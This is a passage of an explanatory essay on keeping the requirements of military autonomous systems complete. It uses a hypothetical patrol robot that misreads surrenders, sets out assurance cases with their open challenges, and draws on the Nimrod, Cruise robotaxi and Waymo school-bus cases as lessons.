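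The strongest reason to adopt the proposal is that it would make every sponsor state at the start what the system must do about people whom the law protects, or explain why it need do nothing. The sponsor of the patrol robot would have had to do this. These parameters also seem to influence testing. Directive 3000.09 requires adequate testing even for systems that lack a survivability parameter, which suggests that somebody had used the lack of one as an excuse for inadequate testing.

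However, a single parameter called "ethical safeguards" could hide a serious failure, as the readiness scores can. It would work better to require the sponsor to name specific behaviours and set a limit for each, such as a maximum share of surrendering people who are still flagged as threats two seconds after they surrender. The sponsor could still choose behaviours that are easy to get right, so a lawyer from outside the programme should approve the list.

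The proposal also needs a different rule or law to make it binding, because the department is dismantling the process that made parameters mandatory. Officials could add it to the next version of Directive 3000.09, but then it would not apply to unarmed systems such as the patrol robot. The services' own rules for requirements, or an act of Congress, could cover both armed and unarmed systems.

### Britain and Australia

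Britain and Australia have ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them directly. That article doesn't specify who carries out the review. In Britain, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre do it for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, published in November 2024, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. A British tester can approach one of these officers about the patrol robot even though it isn't a weapon.

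At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, Australia described its arrangements as a layered system of control, running from legal review and design through testing and training to orders in the field. A layered system suits a duty like the one about surrender, which the programme has to divide among the robot, the operator and the commander. Neither country's published arrangements appear to give an individual tester a veto.

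### The case for fielding faster

While a machine undergoes extra testing, soldiers do the job without it. This argument against extra testing is strongest for defences against drones, because the people waiting for them are already under attack. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to approve such defences faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the main instructions, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November.

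Commanders must weigh the risk of delaying the system as well as the risk of using it. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials who see low or manageable risk in the test results must issue interim or conditional approvals, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

Faster fielding can also expose missing requirements sooner, since users do things that test planners didn't think of. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of Project Agincourt wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems to expand. They also promised not to declare systems ready "on paper". Under this approach, a robot that passed its tests but frustrated the soldiers using it would probably not stay in use for long.

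Users notice some omissions much more readily than others. If a robot blocks a doorway, the patrol complains the same day. If it flags a man who is trying to surrender and the soldiers shoot him, they may report that the robot warned them about a gunman. Combat performance therefore reveals missing operational requirements reasonably well, but it is a poor way to discover duties to people outside the patrol.

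The counter-drone rules have a similar weakness. Officials must reuse approvals and test results from other services when the threat is the same. This avoids repeating good work, but later users inherit any gaps in the first service's testing. A refusal also requires a signed explanation, while ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for an approval. Requiring whoever approves a system to sign a list of untested conditions would take little time and partly correct this imbalance.

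Adding a missing requirement seldom has to delay fielding for years. At 30 a day, a team could stage 299 surrenders in ten days. Retraining the classifier would take longer, but the programme could meanwhile field the robot to send pictures without flags, or restrict it to roads where it is unlikely to meet anyone. An interim approval is defensible if it includes such a restriction and an expiry date.

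### Recording an omission in an assurance case

A limitation in a test report is easy to lose, because the people who approve the next version may never open the old report. An assurance case keeps the limitation linked to the decision it affects. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given setting. British defence programmes have long used safety cases, which are assurance cases that deal with safety.

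The authors of the case start with a claim, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. Anyone who doubts part of the argument can add a challenge, which specialists call a defeater. Part of the patrol robot's case might look like this:

```
CLAIM: The patrol can use the robot in a crowded street
       without extra danger to people the law protects.

  1. The operator can check every flag.
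     Evidence: 200 encounters, each flag with a picture.

  2. The operator learns when a flagged person surrenders.
     Evidence: none.
     CHALLENGE (open): in 40 staged surrenders,
     the threat flag stayed on the screen every time.

  CHALLENGE to the argument (open): claims 1 and 2 could
  both be true and the robot could still endanger the wounded.
```

Someone can challenge a claim directly, as with the 40 surrenders, or question its evidence, for example because all the role-players came from one regiment. They can also accept every smaller claim but deny that together they establish the main one. A missing requirement often calls for this last kind of challenge. Neither smaller claim covers the wounded, so better evidence for those claims wouldn't help the wounded.

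The programme can close a challenge by adding a requirement and showing that the robot meets it, or by narrowing the main claim, for example from "a crowded street" to "an empty road". An official can also accept the risk, in which case the record should name the official and remain visible to whoever makes the next decision. Marking an accepted risk as "resolved" would mislead later readers.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how a safety case can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In his 2009 official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had handed over the Nimrod safety case with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and had given its customer the impression that the work was complete. The documents listed the open items, but the people relying on the case did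 not know how many there were. The first page of a safety case should give the number of open challenges and the worst of them.

### The Cruise robotaxi

Companies that run driverless taxis have had to add requirements after incidents on public roads, and these cases are much better documented publicly than those involving military systems.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

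The engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise and found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic, which is sensible after a scrape with another car. The missing requirement was to stay still whenever somebody might be under the car, which a human driver would know without being told. The design also relied on the domain assumption that the software would identify the type of collision correctly.

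California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would remain stationary after a collision like this one. The new requirement came about five weeks after the collision, and the regulator kept the cars off the road in the meantime.

In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a test fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal this requirement before the cars entered service. A hazard analyst who asked when moving after a collision would be unsafe might have found the requirement in an afternoon, though this is easier to claim in hindsight.

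Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also omitted that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian it hit, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Regulators who knew only about the collision would have looked for faults in the taxi's braking, and could not have asked for the requirement that was missing.

### Waymo and school buses

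In September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. US states already required drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, with some exceptions for divided roads. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the stop arm.

On that account, the car may have had a rule for school buses but none for a bus whose signals it couldn't see. A careful driver who sees a school bus stopped at an angle across the road would wait. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement (R) was known, but the specification (S) did not satisfy it.

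NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported more illegal passes after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation. According to its preliminary report, a remote worker responding to a query from one of the cars wrongly said that the bus ahead did not have its signals on.

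Cruise's missing requirement was fairly easy to state once investigators knew what had happened, and the company could replay the collision to check its remedy. Waymo's took at least two attempts, partly because buses stop in many positions and partly because the solution had come to involve a person. A programme that adopts a new requirement should therefore keep the challenge open in the assurance case until the changed system has passed a new test, preferably one with situations the engineers haven't seen.

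### Why the requirements go out of date

Even a good set of requirements covers only the system's use at the time of writing. Several ordinary changes would make the patrol robot's requirements incomplete again.

| Change | What becomes missing or wrong |
|---|---|
| Soldiers start sending the robot into houses | It has no requirement about closed doors or people who are asleep |
| New rules of engagement treat a local militia as friendly | The robot can't distinguish the militia from other armed people |
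| The contractor retrains the classifier on night images | Nobody knows whether it still recognises a raised rifle by day |
| Another machine starts acting on the robot's flags | The operator no longer has time to check the picture |

The last change is plausible. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, whereas officials say a human currently starts the action. According to the NDTV story, the doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. A requirement to give the operator ten seconds for review would not protect anyone if another system had already acted.

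The law could change as well. In November 2026, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over two years, though it may not be binding, as Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports from press accounts. The same month, the US treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no significant military operation should rest on an AI decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that nobody has published rules or explained how much human involvement would be enough. Engineers can't write a requirement from either statement yet, but a programme that expects its robot to serve into the 2030s should assign somebody to follow both.

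For armed systems, Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Scharre considers this one of the most consequential additions of 2023. Someone must still decide whether retraining a classifier is a substantial change. The amount of new data is a poor guide, since a small update can alter an important behaviour. Rerunning the old surrender tests on the new model would provide better evidence.

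The directive also requires checks after operational testing to confirm that software changes have not degraded "critical safety features". An update could remove a behaviour that isn't on the list of critical features and still pass these checks. A tester who gets a surrender requirement adopted should therefore make sure it goes on that list too.

Before fielding, the programme must have a way to monitor changes in the environment, the data and how people use the system. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Monitoring only for faults would not be enough, because a robot that flags a surrendering man records no fault. The programme could review a random sample of flags each month, along with every case in which an operator dismissed a flag or soldiers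 found that a person was not a threat. The reviewers should include someone who can propose a new requirement. Operators also need to hear what happened to the requirements they suggested, or they will stop suggesting them.
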